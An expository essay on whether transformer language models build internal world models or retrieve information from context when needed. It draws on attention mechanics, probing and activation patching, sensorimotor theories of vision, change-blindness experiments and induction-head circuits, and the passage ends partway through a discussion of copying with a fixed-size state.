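# Internal world models and external context in the interpretation of AI systems

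## How a transformer reads its context, and what interpreters look for inside it

A language model is a neural network that takes in a text and computes how probable each possible next word is. Almost all current ones are transformers, a design that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues introduced in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). The network learns its procedure in training, rather than having it written by a programmer, and stores it as a very large set of numbers called weights. Interpretability researchers try to work out what that procedure is. Many of them have looked for a world model, which is an internal state that corresponds systematically to the state of whatever the text describes and that a simple function can read out. They disagree about whether language models have, or would need, such states.

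A short story will serve as the example throughout:

> The key is in the red box. Ann moves it to the blue box. Bob swaps the contents of the blue and green boxes.

Any reader can work out that the key ends up in the green box, although no single sentence of the story contains this fact and the last sentence does not mention the key. If a language model receives the story followed by "The key is now in the" and gives "green" the highest probability, it has combined three sentences somewhere between input and output. Interpreters disagree about when it does so and what information it holds in the meantime.

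Language models can do tasks of this kind, up to a point. In a test that Najoung Kim and Sebastian Schuster devised in 2023, a model reads a description of what seven boxes contain, then a series of operations that change the contents, and must list what each box holds at the end. *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models* (2024) used this test with one to twelve operations and counted untouched boxes separately, because a model can get those right by copying the opening description. The early results suggested that only fairly large models with heavy training on program code could follow the changes. *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (2026) tested models on natural narratives instead of numbered boxes and found that much smaller ones succeed, so part of the earlier difficulty probably lay in the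 format. These results don't show how the models do it. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, point out that a program could predict every board position in tic-tac-toe from a stored table of move sequences, and that it would not be helpful to credit the program with a model of the game.

There are two main views. In the first, the network keeps a situation state, a record of the current facts of the particular case, and updates it with each sentence, so the green box is already marked as the key's location when the story ends. In the second, the network keeps no such record and performs a look-up, fetching and combining the relevant pieces of text only when a prediction requires them. This view borrows from a theory of vision the idea that a source one can consult again serves as an outside memory. In *Do Language Models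 Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) present nearly the same choice as two hypotheses about the boxes test.

### Tokens, layers and activations

A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If each word and full stop in the story counts as one token, the story has 27. They make up the context, which is the sequence of tokens the model receives plus any it has written so far.

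The network first replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers, and includes information about the token's position in the sequence. Each vector had 512 numbers in the original transformer, and *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) puts the figure for large models in the tens of thousands. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, of which GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has 96. The vector at one token position after one layer is called an activation. For the story's 27 tokens, a network as deep as GPT-3 computes 2,592 activations (27 × 96). It turns the last layer's activation at the last position into probabilities for the next token.

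Each layer has two parts. Attention brings information from earlier positions to the current one, and a feed-forward network processes each position separately. Each part adds its result to the position's vector instead of replacing it. Elhage and colleagues call this running sum the residual stream and describe it as a communication channel between layers, because what one layer adds remains available to every later layer unless another component cancels it.

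### Attention with small numbers

Attention is the only place where information moves from one token to another, so only attention can combine information from the three sentences. Each layer has several attention heads that run in parallel (eight in the original design). A head computes three vectors from each position's activation: a query, a key and a value. Because the story also has a key in it, this section calls the vector a "key vector". According to *KV Cache Compression Through the Lens of Transform Coding* (2026), the query roughly represents the information a token needs, the key vector what it offers, and the value the content it contributes.

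The head compares the query at the current position with the key vector at each earlier position by taking their dot product: multiply the two vectors number by number and add up the products. It divides each result by the square root of the vectors' length and applies the softmax function, which turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one. The output is the average of the values under those weights. In the notation of Vaswani and colleagues:

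Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √dₖ) V

A hypothetical head connects pronouns with the nouns they stand for. Its query at the word "it" in the second sentence is (2, 1, 0, 0). This example includes only three of the earlier tokens, and its numbers are invented and far smaller than real ones.

| Earlier token | Key vector | Dot product | Divided by √4 | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
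| key | (1, 2, 0, 1) | 4 | 2 | 0.67 | (10, 0) |
| box | (0, 2, 1, 0) | 2 | 1 | 0.24 | (0, 10) |
| red | (0, 0, 2, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0.09 | (0, 0) |

The softmax raises e to the power of each score, which gives 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and divides each by their total, 11.11. The head's output is about (6.7, 2.4), which comes mostly from the value at "key". The network projects this output back to full length and adds it to the vector at "it", which now carries information about the key as well as the pronoun.

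An attention head at "it" cannot draw on "blue" or anything in the third sentence, because language models of this type mask all later positions. They set those positions' scores to minus infinity before the softmax, which makes the corresponding attention weights zero.

### What attention reads above the first layer

In the first layer, attention reads vectors that each reflect a single token and its position. In later layers, it reads vectors that earlier layers have already updated. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) gives the formula: a head in layer *l* computes its queries, key vectors and values from the activations of layer *l* − 1. When a second-layer head at "swaps" attends to "it", the head receives a vector into which the first layer has already mixed information about the key. By the middle layers, the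 vector at the second full stop could contain the result "key, now in blue". The architecture allows this but doesn't require it, so whether it happens depends on training.

Two restrictions shape what a transformer can do with this processed material. The blogger nostalgebraist explains the first in *information flow in transformers*, which describes the network as a program with one memory block per layer, each with a cell for every token position. The program visits each block once, in order, writing to the current token's cell and reading the cells up to that position. So when an earlier position produces a result in one layer, later positions can use it only in deeper layers. If "now in blue" takes shape in layer 20 at the second full stop, the model can start applying Bob's swap to it in layer 21 at the earliest. This restriction exists so that training can process all positions of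 a text at once, though it looks wasteful when a model produces text one token at a time, since the finished results for earlier tokens are already in memory.

The other restriction, which follows from the mask, is that a transformer cannot correct an old record. The network computes the activations at "red" in the first sentence without access to anything Ann or Bob does later, and those activations stay the same however the story continues. The network can only write a new record at a later position and, if it has learned to, give the old one less weight. Recurrent networks, an older design, instead carry a single internal state from token to token and overwrite it at each step.

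In practice, a transformer stores the key and value vectors from every layer and position in a key-value cache so that attention can reuse them. It first fills the cache by processing the whole context in parallel, a phase *InfoFlow KV* (2026) calls prefilling. After that, it runs the computation only for each new token and grows the cache by adding that token's key and value vectors.

The literature describes a transformer's memory in two ways that seem incompatible but are both defensible. *Bottlenecked Transformers* (2025) treats the key-value cache as the model's memory state, which each new token extends. *Exploring State Tracking Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2025) holds that the only memory a transformer has while it runs is its input window, the stretch of text it can take in. The cache contains no information beyond what the context and the weights determine, since one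 could delete it after every token and recompute it from the text with the same result, though this would take far more computation. But the cache does store the results of earlier processing. The cached vectors for "Bob swaps the contents", for example, may already reflect which boxes Bob has to do with and what was in them, which those words alone don't specify. A claim that a transformer "consults its context" can therefore refer to the text or to these stored results, and which one it refers to affects whether anything inside the transformer should be called a model.

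### What the weights hold and what one text adds

Training sets the weights, which then stay the same whatever text the network receives. They hold general knowledge, such as that Paris is in France, that a box can contain a key, and that swapping two things puts each in the other's place. *Embodied AI Agents* (2025) lists the weights as a fixed memory, separate from working memory in the activations and from external memory that a system accesses through some special mechanism. Ferrando and colleagues describe one way the weights can supply stored information. The first matrix of a feed-forward network acts as a set of pattern detectors, and each detector that responds adds a corresponding vector from the second matrix to the residual stream.

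Such knowledge cannot determine where Ann's key is, because the key exists in one story, and a different story with the same opening may leave it somewhere else. The key's location is part of the situation state, which has to come from the context. Andreas (2024), in a talk entitled *Language Models as World Models*, explains this state using the idea from linguistics that each sentence updates a record of what the text has established so far. After the first sentence the record places the key in the red box; after the second, in the blue; after the third, in the green. The record also has gaps, as it should. The blue box now holds whatever the green box held before, and the story gives no information about what that was. Andreas's own example of an unstated consequence is that when one person gives a thing to another, the first no longer has it and the second does, although the sentence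 mentions only the giving.

The two kinds of information work together, since getting from the third sentence to the green box takes general knowledge of swapping, but they are separate objects of study. Finding a map of the world's cities inside a language model would show what training put into the weights, but not whether the same network can follow one key through three sentences. The internal-model view and the look-up view disagree mainly about how the network handles the key.

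### Probes and interventions

A probe is a simple classifier that a researcher trains to read a chosen property from a network's activations. For the story, the researcher would write a few thousand variants with different boxes and events, run the language model on each, save the activation at the last full stop from some layer, and label it with the box that actually holds the key. The classifier is trained on most of these pairs and tested on the rest, while the language model stays unchanged. With three boxes, guessing would be right a third of the time. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced the linear version, which computes only a weighted sum of the activation's numbers for each answer. Andreas explains why the probe should be this simple. A powerful classifier might work out the key's location from traces of the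 words, and its success would then be evidence about the classifier rather than the language model. Even a simple probe needs controls against that possibility. A good score shows only that the information is in the activations. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, identifies this as a main limitation of the method, because the probe and the model are trained separately and nothing in the procedure establishes that the model uses what the probe finds.

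An intervention addresses that gap by changing activations and checking whether the output changes as predicted. The usual method is activation patching, which *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes as overwriting some activations during one run with activations saved from a run on a different input. *PatchLens* (2026) uses the prompts "The Eiffel Tower is in", which leads to "Paris", and "The Colosseum is in", which leads to "Rome". A third run uses the Colosseum prompt but inserts, at one layer and one position, the activation from the Eiffel Tower run. If the output moves towards "Paris", that activation contains enough of the information distinguishing the two prompts to shift the output. In the key example, the second input could be a story in which Bob swaps the blue and red boxes, so that the key ends up in the red one. A researcher who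 suspects that the activation at the last full stop holds the key's location would copy it from that story's run into the original run and check whether the output changes from "green" to "red". A null result is harder to interpret, since the information may be elsewhere, and Ferrando and colleagues note that later components sometimes compensate for the change.

### A definition of a world model

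Researchers have used "world model" for so many things that arguments about it often go nowhere. Li and colleagues try to fix this with a definition that experiments can test. They start from a world W, which an observation process α turns into data X. A network computes an output from X, and one can cut that computation in the middle: a first part f₁ leads from the data to internal activations Z, and a second part leads from Z to the output. The network contains a world model M if there are two further functions, φ₁ from the world to M and g from the activations to M, such that

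φ₁ = g ∘ f₁ ∘ α

In the example, W is the scene with Ann, Bob and the boxes, α is the writing of the story, X is the 27 tokens, and M contains the three possible locations of the key. The equation compares two ways to locate the key. The first, φ₁, is to inspect the scene and note which box holds it. The second is to write the story down, run the network halfway and apply a probe to the activations. If the two agree across the whole range of scenes, the activations contain a model of where the key is. Li and colleagues accept approximate agreement, since networks are rarely exact. They require the network only to represent the current state, not to simulate what an action would do to it.

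The equation is too easy to satisfy if g can be any function, because some function will always fit. The researcher must therefore restrict both φ₁ and g in advance to a class of simple functions. These are commonly linear functions for g, and may be any functions a person can readily understand for φ₁ when the world has no precise mathematical form.

A further condition rules out models that the network did not have to build. Li and colleagues call a world model "learned" only if no function from the same simple class can read it directly from the input. If linear probes are the standard for the activations, then a linear function of the text itself must fail. The story as written would not pass, for a crude reason: the key ends in the green box, and "green" is also the last colour in the text. A probe could succeed by reporting the last colour. Varying the story changes this. Let Ann move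 the key to any of the three boxes (with the first sentence adjusted so that it starts somewhere else), and let Bob swap any two. The key then ends up as follows:

| Ann moves the key to | Bob swaps red and blue | Bob swaps blue and green | Bob swaps red and green |
|---|---|---|---|
| red | blue | red | green |
| blue | red | green | blue |
| green | green | blue | red |

No linear classifier on the words can get all nine stories right. Such a classifier scores each colour by adding a number that depends on Ann's box to one that depends on Bob's swap, then picks the colour with the highest score. Each colour occurs once in every row and once in every column, so the three stories that end in green include every row and every column exactly once, and so do the three that end in blue. Green's total score is therefore the same over both sets of stories, and so is blue's. A classifier without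 errors would need green's total to exceed blue's over the first set and blue's to exceed green's over the second, which is impossible when neither total changes. If a linear probe does succeed on the activations for such stories, the network has combined the information about Ann's box and Bob's swap nonlinearly.

In 2023, Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark reported that the activations of language models contain linear representations of geography. Li and colleagues reply that simple counts of which words occur near each other already contain a rough linear map of geographic facts, so it would take more work to show that the networks learned their maps.

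They also call a world model "emergent" only if no equally simple function can recover it from the output, so it matters where one probes. After "The key is now in the", the output is more or less the key's location, and a probe there would find something any network would need in order to answer. At the last full stop, nobody has asked anything yet, and the next word might be "Then" or "Carol". An accurate probe there would be much more surprising, and that is where the two views' predictions differ.

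A world model counts as "causal" if the output, or some aspect of it, depends on the model in a regular way. Interventions test for this dependence, but transformers complicate the test. Li and colleagues take Z to be the activations at all token positions of a layer, because only the full set carries everything that passes from input to output. If an experimenter edits a single position, the others still contain information about the original story, and attention heads in later layers can use it.

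## The sensorimotor case against an internal copy of the world

The idea of an outside memory comes from the psychology of vision, where it began as an answer to an old puzzle. Only the centre of the retina picks up fine detail, each eye has a blind spot where the optic nerve leaves it, and the eyes jump to a new position three or four times a second, in movements called saccades. Yet people think they see a stable, detailed scene with no holes in it. Many vision scientists inferred that the brain corrects these defects and combines successive glimpses into a detailed internal model, and that seeing consists in having that model. Noë, Pessoa and Thompson (2000), in *Beyond the Grand Illusion*, call this the reconstructionist conception of vision.

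O'Regan (1992), in *Solving the "real" mysteries of visual perception*, proposed instead that the scene itself can act as an external memory store. The scene remains there between glimpses, so a person can retrieve an item from it by turning their eyes to that item. O'Regan and Noë (2001), in *A sensorimotor account of vision and visual consciousness*, compare this with ordinary remembering. Someone at the office knows a great deal about their home but is not thinking about most of it. While they recall the kitchen, they are not thinking about the bedroom, though they could recall that too. The details of a visible scene are available in much the same way, except that they are stored outside the head.

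### Seeing as a skill

An external store is useful only to someone who knows how to get things out of it. For vision, O'Regan and Noë take this know-how to be a practical grasp of sensorimotor contingencies, the rules by which sensory input changes when the perceiver moves. They introduce the idea by imagining a remote-controlled vessel exploring the wreck of the Titanic. A sea monster has mixed up the connections in the control cable, so the engineers no longer know which light belongs to which sensor or which lever drives which motor. The engineers can still work this out by pressing buttons and watching how the display changes.

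The brain is in a similar position, they argue, because nothing in a nerve signal marks it as coming from the eye rather than the ear. Visual and auditory signals differ in how they change with movement. A blink interrupts visual input but doesn't affect hearing. Walking forwards makes the image on the retina expand, whereas moving the head towards a sound makes it louder but barely changes its pitch.

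Other rules depend on the object. Suppose the eye moves along a straight line, which for simplicity is infinitely long. The line's image covers the same receptors after the movement as before, so the input does not change. If the eye moves off the line, the input changes drastically. The input stays the same along the line whatever code the brain uses. If the fibres of the optic nerve were scrambled at random, so that the line produced no straight pattern anywhere in the brain, moving the eye along it would still leave the pattern of activity unchanged. The brain could therefore detect straightness from this rule without first producing a straight internal image.

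Knowledge of this kind is a skill, and few people could put it into words. O'Regan and Noë compare it to a missile guidance system, which stays on its target by responding correctly when, for instance, a left turn shifts the target's image to the right. A driver deep in conversation can use this skill to adjust to the red car ahead without noticing that it is red. To be aware of the colour, the driver must also be using the skill in thinking, planning or speaking.

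People can see without moving their eyes, which seems to be a problem for a theory that treats seeing as a kind of exploration. In a 1976 experiment by Mary Potter that O'Regan and Noë discuss, viewers picked out a target picture from a series shown at one picture every 125 milliseconds, too fast for an eye movement. O'Regan and Noë reply that viewers may recognise familiar things from a few distinctive features. They cite a study in which O'Regan and Tatjana Nazir asked people to learn three unfamiliar symbols resembling Chinese characters. People could look at the centre of a symbol for as long as they kept their eyes still, but it vanished when their eyes moved. They needed hundreds of trials to tell the symbols apart, and afterwards they often failed to recognise one that appeared as little as half a degree from the learned position. Looking steadily at a symbol evidently did not give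 them an internal picture that they could use to recognise it in other positions. However, the study tested how people learn new shapes, and the rapid recognition of familiar ones remains an exception that the theory has to accommodate.

### What the theory denies

O'Regan and Noë use the analogy of a refrigerator light to explain how viewers could process only a few details at a time without noticing that most of the scene is missing. The light seems to be always on because it is on whenever anyone opens the door to check. Similarly, a viewer who wonders whether she is seeing some part of the scene turns her attention to it, and so sees it. Viewers would therefore have the impression of seeing everything if they could see any detail just by glancing at it, so that impression is not evidence of a complete internal picture.

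In vision, a sudden change in the image, which psychologists call a transient, also draws attention to the place where it happened, so the viewer doesn't have to keep checking. Ordinary memory gives no such alert when someone forgets a Latin noun overnight. O'Regan and Noë think these visual alerts explain much of why a visible scene seems more vivid than, say, a precipice you know is behind you.

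O'Regan and Noë write that "the only pictorial or 3D version required is the real outside version", and they reject the idea that activating an inner version would explain the experience of seeing. They do not deny that the brain processes visual information, and they accept that the cortex contains maps that are laid out like the retina and hold information about the world. They also accept that some neural processes behave as if they were filling in missing parts of an image, and dispute only that the brain uses them to complete an internal picture. They think the blind spot works like the gap between two fingers when a hand explores a face. The nose can lie in that gap without anyone feeling that it has gone, and the gap is part of how one finds out about the nose.

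The sensorimotor case combines two separate arguments. The first is that an inner picture, however detailed, would not explain conscious experience, because there is nobody inside to look at it. The second is that the brain does not need to store information it can get from the world when needed. Someone might accept the first argument and still think that the brain stores a good deal, because stored information is useful for other purposes. Only the second argument bears on whether a system that can consult its source again needs an internal model.

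The theory still leaves a lot stored in the brain. The perceiver has to know how to direct the eyes and what changes to expect. This is general knowledge about seeing, in the form of rules. O'Regan and Noë suggest that the brain may also hold information about eye position, mixed with information from the retina, and that this could guide a hand to an object without a map of the scene. Their argument also doesn't rule out a compact record of particular facts. A memory that the scissors are in the left-hand drawer could count as a world model under Li and colleagues' definition, though it is nothing like a picture of the drawer.

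Perception without a full internal picture of the world can be inconsistent. Smeets and Brenner (2001), in *The absence of representations causes inconsistence in visual perception*, support O'Regan and Noë with two further categories of results, which they think are easy to understand if people probe the world only when they need specific information. A perceiver who gets an object's size from one probe and its position from another has no single model to make the two agree.

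### Robots without a central model

The roboticist Rodney Brooks reached a similar position by building machines. In a conventional design, one unit would turn the sensor readings into a description of the room, a second would use the description to plan a route, and a third would drive the wheels. Brooks (1991), in *Intelligence Without Representation*, rejected this division into units that communicate through representations. He divided his robots into activities that run in parallel, each with its own connection to the world through sensing and action. One activity might only turn the robot away from whatever its sensors register as close. It needs no information about what the object is or where it is in the room, and if someone moves the object, the next sensor reading will reflect that. Brooks reported that a series of mobile robots built this way operated unsupervised in ordinary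 offices. O'Regan and Noë cite him for the slogan that the world is its own best model.

Readers often took the paper to recommend no representation at all, as Brooks later observed in a passage quoted by Jordanous (2020) in *Intelligence without Representation: A Historical Perspective*. His description of traditional artificial intelligence shows more clearly what he opposed. He wrote that researchers in that tradition had come to accept that a system needs an objective model of the world, which identifies individual things, tracks them over time, and corresponds one-to-one with what is there. Brooks was therefore rejecting more than pictorial models. A list with the entry "chair 3: by the window" has no pictorial detail, but it is the sort of record he wanted his robots to do without.

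How far the robots support the general claim depends on their tasks. A robot avoiding a chair needs to detect it only when it gets near, and by then the chair is within sensor range. If the robot had to return to a charger in another room, its sensors could not detect the charger when it set off, so it would need a stored location, a signal or marked trail to follow, or time to search. Success at tasks like avoiding chairs shows that a machine can behave sensibly in a real, changing environment without a central model, which many researchers had doubted. It does not show whether a machine could manage tasks like returning to a distant charger without one.

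### Changes that people miss

O'Regan and Noë say the experiments they cite are not tests of their theory in the usual sense, because it is a general framework for studying vision. The experiments do count against the older idea that the brain pastes successive glimpses into an internal panorama. To place each glimpse correctly, the brain would need to know where the eyes were pointing. Measurements suggest that any signal carrying this information registers a movement up to 200 milliseconds before the eyes start to move, and becomes accurate only about a second after they arrive. The eyes make three or four saccades a second, so they would have moved several more times by then. The brain might instead align glimpses by matching their contents, so the poor signal rules out only one way of building a panorama. But experimenters have also looked directly for a fused image, by showing one part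 of a stimulus before a saccade and another part after it. O'Regan and Noë report that reviews of this work found no fusion, except perhaps in a very small area around the point the eyes are moving to.

If the brain kept a detailed picture, people should be good at noticing when the scene no longer matches it. Rensink, O'Regan and Clark (1997), in *To See or Not to See*, tested this with 48 colour photographs of real scenes, each paired with an altered version in which one thing had changed colour, moved, appeared or disappeared. The screen showed the original twice and then the altered version twice, each time for 240 milliseconds followed by a blank grey field for 80. This cycle repeated until the observer pressed a key and described the change, or until 60 seconds had passed. The blanks made the whole screen flicker, which masked the brief local signal that would normally have drawn attention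 to the change.

The changes were large, and when the experimenters removed the blanks, observers saw them after an average of 1.4 alternations (0.9 seconds). With the blanks, the time depended on how important the changed part was to the scene. Five other people had described the photographs beforehand. Changes to things that at least three of them mentioned took 7.3 alternations (4.7 seconds) to notice. Changes to things that none of them mentioned took 17.1 (10.9 seconds), although these changes covered a somewhat larger area. For some pictures, observers needed more than 80 alternations, or about 50 seconds.

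Rensink and colleagues then ruled out two simpler explanations. To test whether 240 milliseconds was too short to commit an image to memory, they replaced the blank between identical images with the image itself, so that each version stayed on screen for 560 milliseconds without a break. Performance hardly improved. To test whether the flicker made things hard to see, they named the changing part in advance with a word on the screen. Observers found the change much faster, although knowing what to look for should not have helped if visibility were the problem. Rensink and colleagues concluded that people perceive a change only in what they are attending to, and that the next image overwrites the unattended contents of visual memory.

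People rarely look at photographs on a flickering screen, so Simons and Levin (1998), in *Failure to detect changes to people during a real-world interaction*, tested whether people also miss changes during a conversation on a university campus. An experimenter with a map asked a pedestrian for directions. After 10 to 15 seconds, two people carrying a door walked between them, and during the second or so that the door blocked the view, the experimenter changed places with one of the carriers. The replacement wore different clothes, was about 5 centimetres taller or shorter and had a clearly different voice. Of 15 pedestrians, 7 noticed that they were now talking to someone else, and the other 8 carried on giving directions.

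All 7 who noticed the change were students of about the experimenters' age, and the 8 who missed it were older. Simons and Levin suspected that people look for individual features in members of their own social group and see others mainly as examples of a type. They repeated the experiment with the same two men dressed as construction workers and approached only students. Only 4 of 12 reported the switch when the experimenter asked whether they had seen anything unusual. Another 3 claimed to have noticed it when he asked directly, but could not describe any difference between the two men. The samples are small and, as Simons and Levin acknowledge, giving directions from a map may have taken attention away from the man holding it. Still, the difference between the students in the two experiments suggests that what people retain depends on how they classify what they see.

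One student who missed the switch in the door experiment said that she had seen just a construction worker, not an individual. She had lost his face, shirt and voice, but she remembered that a construction worker was asking her the way to a particular building, which was enough to resume the conversation after the door had passed. The experiment thus shows that a short, abstract record of the situation can survive an interruption that erases the visual detail, although it is usually cited to show how little people retain. Such records are compatible with the outside-memory theory.

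Noë and colleagues describe a third kind of test, in which people copy a pattern of coloured blocks. Mary Hayhoe and two colleagues gave participants a model pattern, loose blocks and a workspace for assembling the copy. The experimenters changed one or several blocks in the model while a participant's eyes were moving. Participants rarely noticed, even though the changes were to blocks they needed for the task. One would expect this if people took from the model only what they needed for the next step and relied on being able to look back for the rest.

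### What a missed change proves

Detecting a change is a good test of storage because the scene contains only its present state, so the viewer cannot look up the earlier one. To notice that a railing has moved, a viewer must take in its original position, retain it through the interruption, take in the new position, compare the two, and be able to report the result. A failure at any of these steps looks the same to the experimenter, but it shows that nothing was stored only if the viewer either never took in the original position or lost it.

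Noë and colleagues raise this problem themselves, although they are sympathetic to the theory. The visual system may produce detailed representations but fail to pass them on to memory or speech. Hayhoe and her colleagues found some sign of this, because people who did not report a change sometimes behaved as if they had registered it. Rensink and colleagues' claim that the new image overwrites the old one also presupposes that there was something to overwrite. People retain an image for about 300 milliseconds after it disappears, so the old image should still have been available when the new one arrived 80 milliseconds later. The flicker experiments therefore count only against a detailed record that lasts and that the viewer can compare with the present scene.

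Simons and Ambinder (2005) review later work showing that people miss changes whenever something diverts their attention from them, and that they detect changes more readily in things central to a scene's meaning. Attention may be necessary for noticing a change, but it is not always sufficient, since people also miss changes to the main actor in a film and to a person they are talking to. This makes it harder to infer what the brain has stored from the changes people miss. Someone who looks straight at a thing, attends to it and still misses a change may have encoded the wrong feature of it, or never compared what they saw before and after the change.

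Memory research also provides direct evidence that people store internal visual representations, as Ryan and Cohen (2001) point out in reply to O'Regan and Noë. These representations contain information about objects and the relations between them, guide where people look next and help them detect changes. Their role in guiding the eyes is a particular problem for any version of the theory in which the world is the only memory. If the eyes go to the place where something used to be, the viewer must have had a record of its location. Without such records, the outside memory would be slow to use, like a library without a catalogue. O'Regan and Noë can accept this finding, since a record of which objects were where is not a picture. But their suggestion that the brain can rely on looking again becomes weaker the more such records it turns out to keep.

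The participants in this debate also disagree about whether the experiments show that ordinary vision is an illusion. O'Regan's original paper described the apparent richness of the visual world as a kind of illusion, which arises because any detail is available as soon as one wants it. Noë and colleagues object that this concedes too much to the reconstructionist. They argue that the lack of a detailed picture in the brain would mean that people don't really see the detail only if seeing it meant having such a picture, and that ordinary perceivers don't believe it does. It seems to perceivers that the detail is in front of them, which it is, and anyone who holds their gaze still can tell that the edges of the view are less clear than the centre. By 2001 O'Regan had adopted this position, and he and Noë argued in their article that a viewer who can quickly shift their eyes or attention to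 any part of a scene really does see the whole scene.

This seems right about what people believe of their own vision, but it does not settle how much the brain stores. Noë and colleagues argue that scientists should not assume an internal model without direct evidence of one. They allow that vision might turn out to need such models to guide action, and they write that this is an empirical question.

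### The price of looking again

The argument that a brain need not store what it can fetch is at bottom about costs, and it is strongest in vision because a look costs so little there. A simple calculation makes the condition explicit. Suppose a task requires the same piece of information *n* times. Each look costs *c* in time and effort, and storing the information at the first look costs a further *s*. Looking every time costs *nc*. Storing costs *c* + *s*, if recall is free. So storing is cheaper when

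(*n* − 1)*c* > *s*

Someone copying a block pattern might need information about a block twice, once to choose the right colour and once to put it in the right place. If the pattern is next to the workspace and a glance takes 0.3 seconds (the figures here are invented), looking again saves time whenever memorising the block would take longer than that. If the pattern is in the next room and each trip takes ten seconds, it is better to memorise the block, and probably several others on the same trip.

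A stored copy can also go out of date. If this risk adds an expected loss *r* to each later use, the condition becomes (*n* − 1)(*c* − *r*) > *s*, and storing is never worthwhile when *r* is greater than *c*. This can happen to a robot in an office where people keep moving the chairs, which is one reason Brooks's design suited its surroundings. The same robot might do better with a map in a locked warehouse, where things rarely move.

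The flicker and door experiments do not test this account, because neither varied how much time or effort a look took. But the account fits their results combined with Ryan and Cohen's. People keep little of the fine detail that a glance would recover, but they do keep compact records of what is there and where, which stay correct for longer and make the next glance quicker. A theory that the brain copies everything would not explain the missed changes, and the well-aimed eye movements would be unexplained if it copied nothing.

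Some philosophers call tasks about absent, past or imagined things "representation-hungry" because looking can't retrieve those things. O'Regan and Noë touch on this problem when they discuss dreams, in which the writing on a card changes every time the dreamer looks at it. They take this as a sign that the visual system cannot keep a scene stable without input from the world. If so, a person who has to act on something out of sight cannot rely on an inner picture of it, and must use a sparser record or go back and look.

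## The case that a transformer looks things up when it needs them

Looking up a fact again is better than storing it when the lookup takes very little computation, as it does in a transformer. In the standard design, attention heads compare their queries with every earlier position whether or not anything useful is there, so fetching a fact from the first sentence of a long story takes no more computation than fetching nothing.

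A recurrent network cannot do this, because it overwrites its single state with each new token xₜ, by a rule of the form sₜ = f(sₜ₋₁, xₜ). Anything the network will need later has to be in the state already, and the state is the same size after ten thousand tokens as after ten. When it reads "The key is in the red box", it must either keep the colour or lose it before anything in the text indicates whether the colour will matter. *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu, 2026) says that recurrent networks filter information as it arrives, whereas a transformer retains its whole history and often postpones the choice of what is relevant until it has to produce something. The paper criticises the transformer and argues for adding recurrence to it, so this description is unlikely to be biased in the transformer's favour.

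Postponing the choice makes sense because most facts in a text never matter again. If twenty people in a story each put something somewhere, there could be questions about every person, object and place, and about what each person saw the others do, but hardly any of them will come up. A network that leaves the sentences in its context and works out only the answer it needs does less computation and is less likely to have discarded an important detail. This argument shows only that the method would be efficient. To find out whether trained transformers use it, researchers have had to analyze particular circuits.

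### Induction heads

The best-understood circuit of this kind is the induction head, which Elhage and colleagues found in two-layer transformers. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines it by its behaviour on a repeated random sequence of tokens. The head attends to the token that followed the previous occurrence of the current token, and raises the probability that the same token will come next. In the paper's notation, [A][B] … [A] leads to [B].

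Suppose the context is "vex lamp nine cup vex". General knowledge of English doesn't help predict the next word, but "lamp" followed "vex" earlier. Two attention heads in successive layers are enough to use that earlier pair to predict "lamp".

| Position | Token | Added by the first head | Matches a query for "vex"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | vex | nothing precedes it | no |
| 2 | lamp | comes after "vex" | yes |
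| 3 | nine | comes after "lamp" | no |
| 4 | cup | comes after "nine" | no |
| 5 | vex | comes after "cup" | no |

The first head attends from each position to the one before it and adds that token's identity to the activation. The second head, the induction head itself, computes its key vectors from these additions. At position 5, its query represents "vex" and matches the key at position 2, where the addition encodes "comes after 'vex'". The value at position 2 carries "lamp", so the head makes "lamp" more likely as the next token. If "lamp" does come next, the same procedure makes "nine" more likely after it, so the pair of heads can repeat a passage of any length.

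When "vex lamp" first appeared, the network did little beyond recording at "lamp" which token came before, as it does at every position. It connected the two words only when "vex" appeared again. Olsson and colleagues also saw signs of a variant of this mechanism in GPT-2. There, one head finds the previous occurrence of the current token and copies its position number, and a later head adds one to that number and attends to the resulting position.

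Olsson and colleagues argue that induction heads may account for most of what transformers learn from their context. They measure this learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. They analysed 34 transformers and removed attention heads one at a time, more than 50,000 times. In small models made only of attention layers, nearly all of the improvement came from induction heads. They did not remove heads from their largest models, so the evidence there is only a correlation. The heads form during the same short stretch of training in which prediction from context suddenly improves. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) supplies some of the missing causal evidence. On artificial sequences, disabling every induction head reduced models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance and badly damaged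 a 3-billion-parameter model, while disabling the same number of other heads did little.

These heads can match more than identical words. In a 13-billion-parameter model, Olsson and colleagues found an induction head that also helps with translation. While the model produces a German sentence, the head attends to the word in the English or French version whose translation comes next. Presumably earlier layers give corresponding words similar vectors, so the same matching procedure works on meanings.

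### Copying with a fixed-size state

Repeating a passage word for word is the purest case of look-up, and it allows an exact comparison between the two designs. Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024), in *Repeat After Me*, asked how well a model with a fixed-size state can copy a random string. Let the string have *L* tokens from an alphabet of *D*, and let the model have |S| possible states. Once the string has ended, everything the model writes follows from its state, so it can produce at most |S| different copies. There are *D*ᴸ equally likely strings, and the error rate is therefore at least

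1 − |S| / *D*ᴸ

A state of 1,000 numbers with 32 bits each holds 32,000 bits. A random token from a vocabulary of 50,000 takes about 15.6 bits, so the state can hold at most about 2,000 such tokens.

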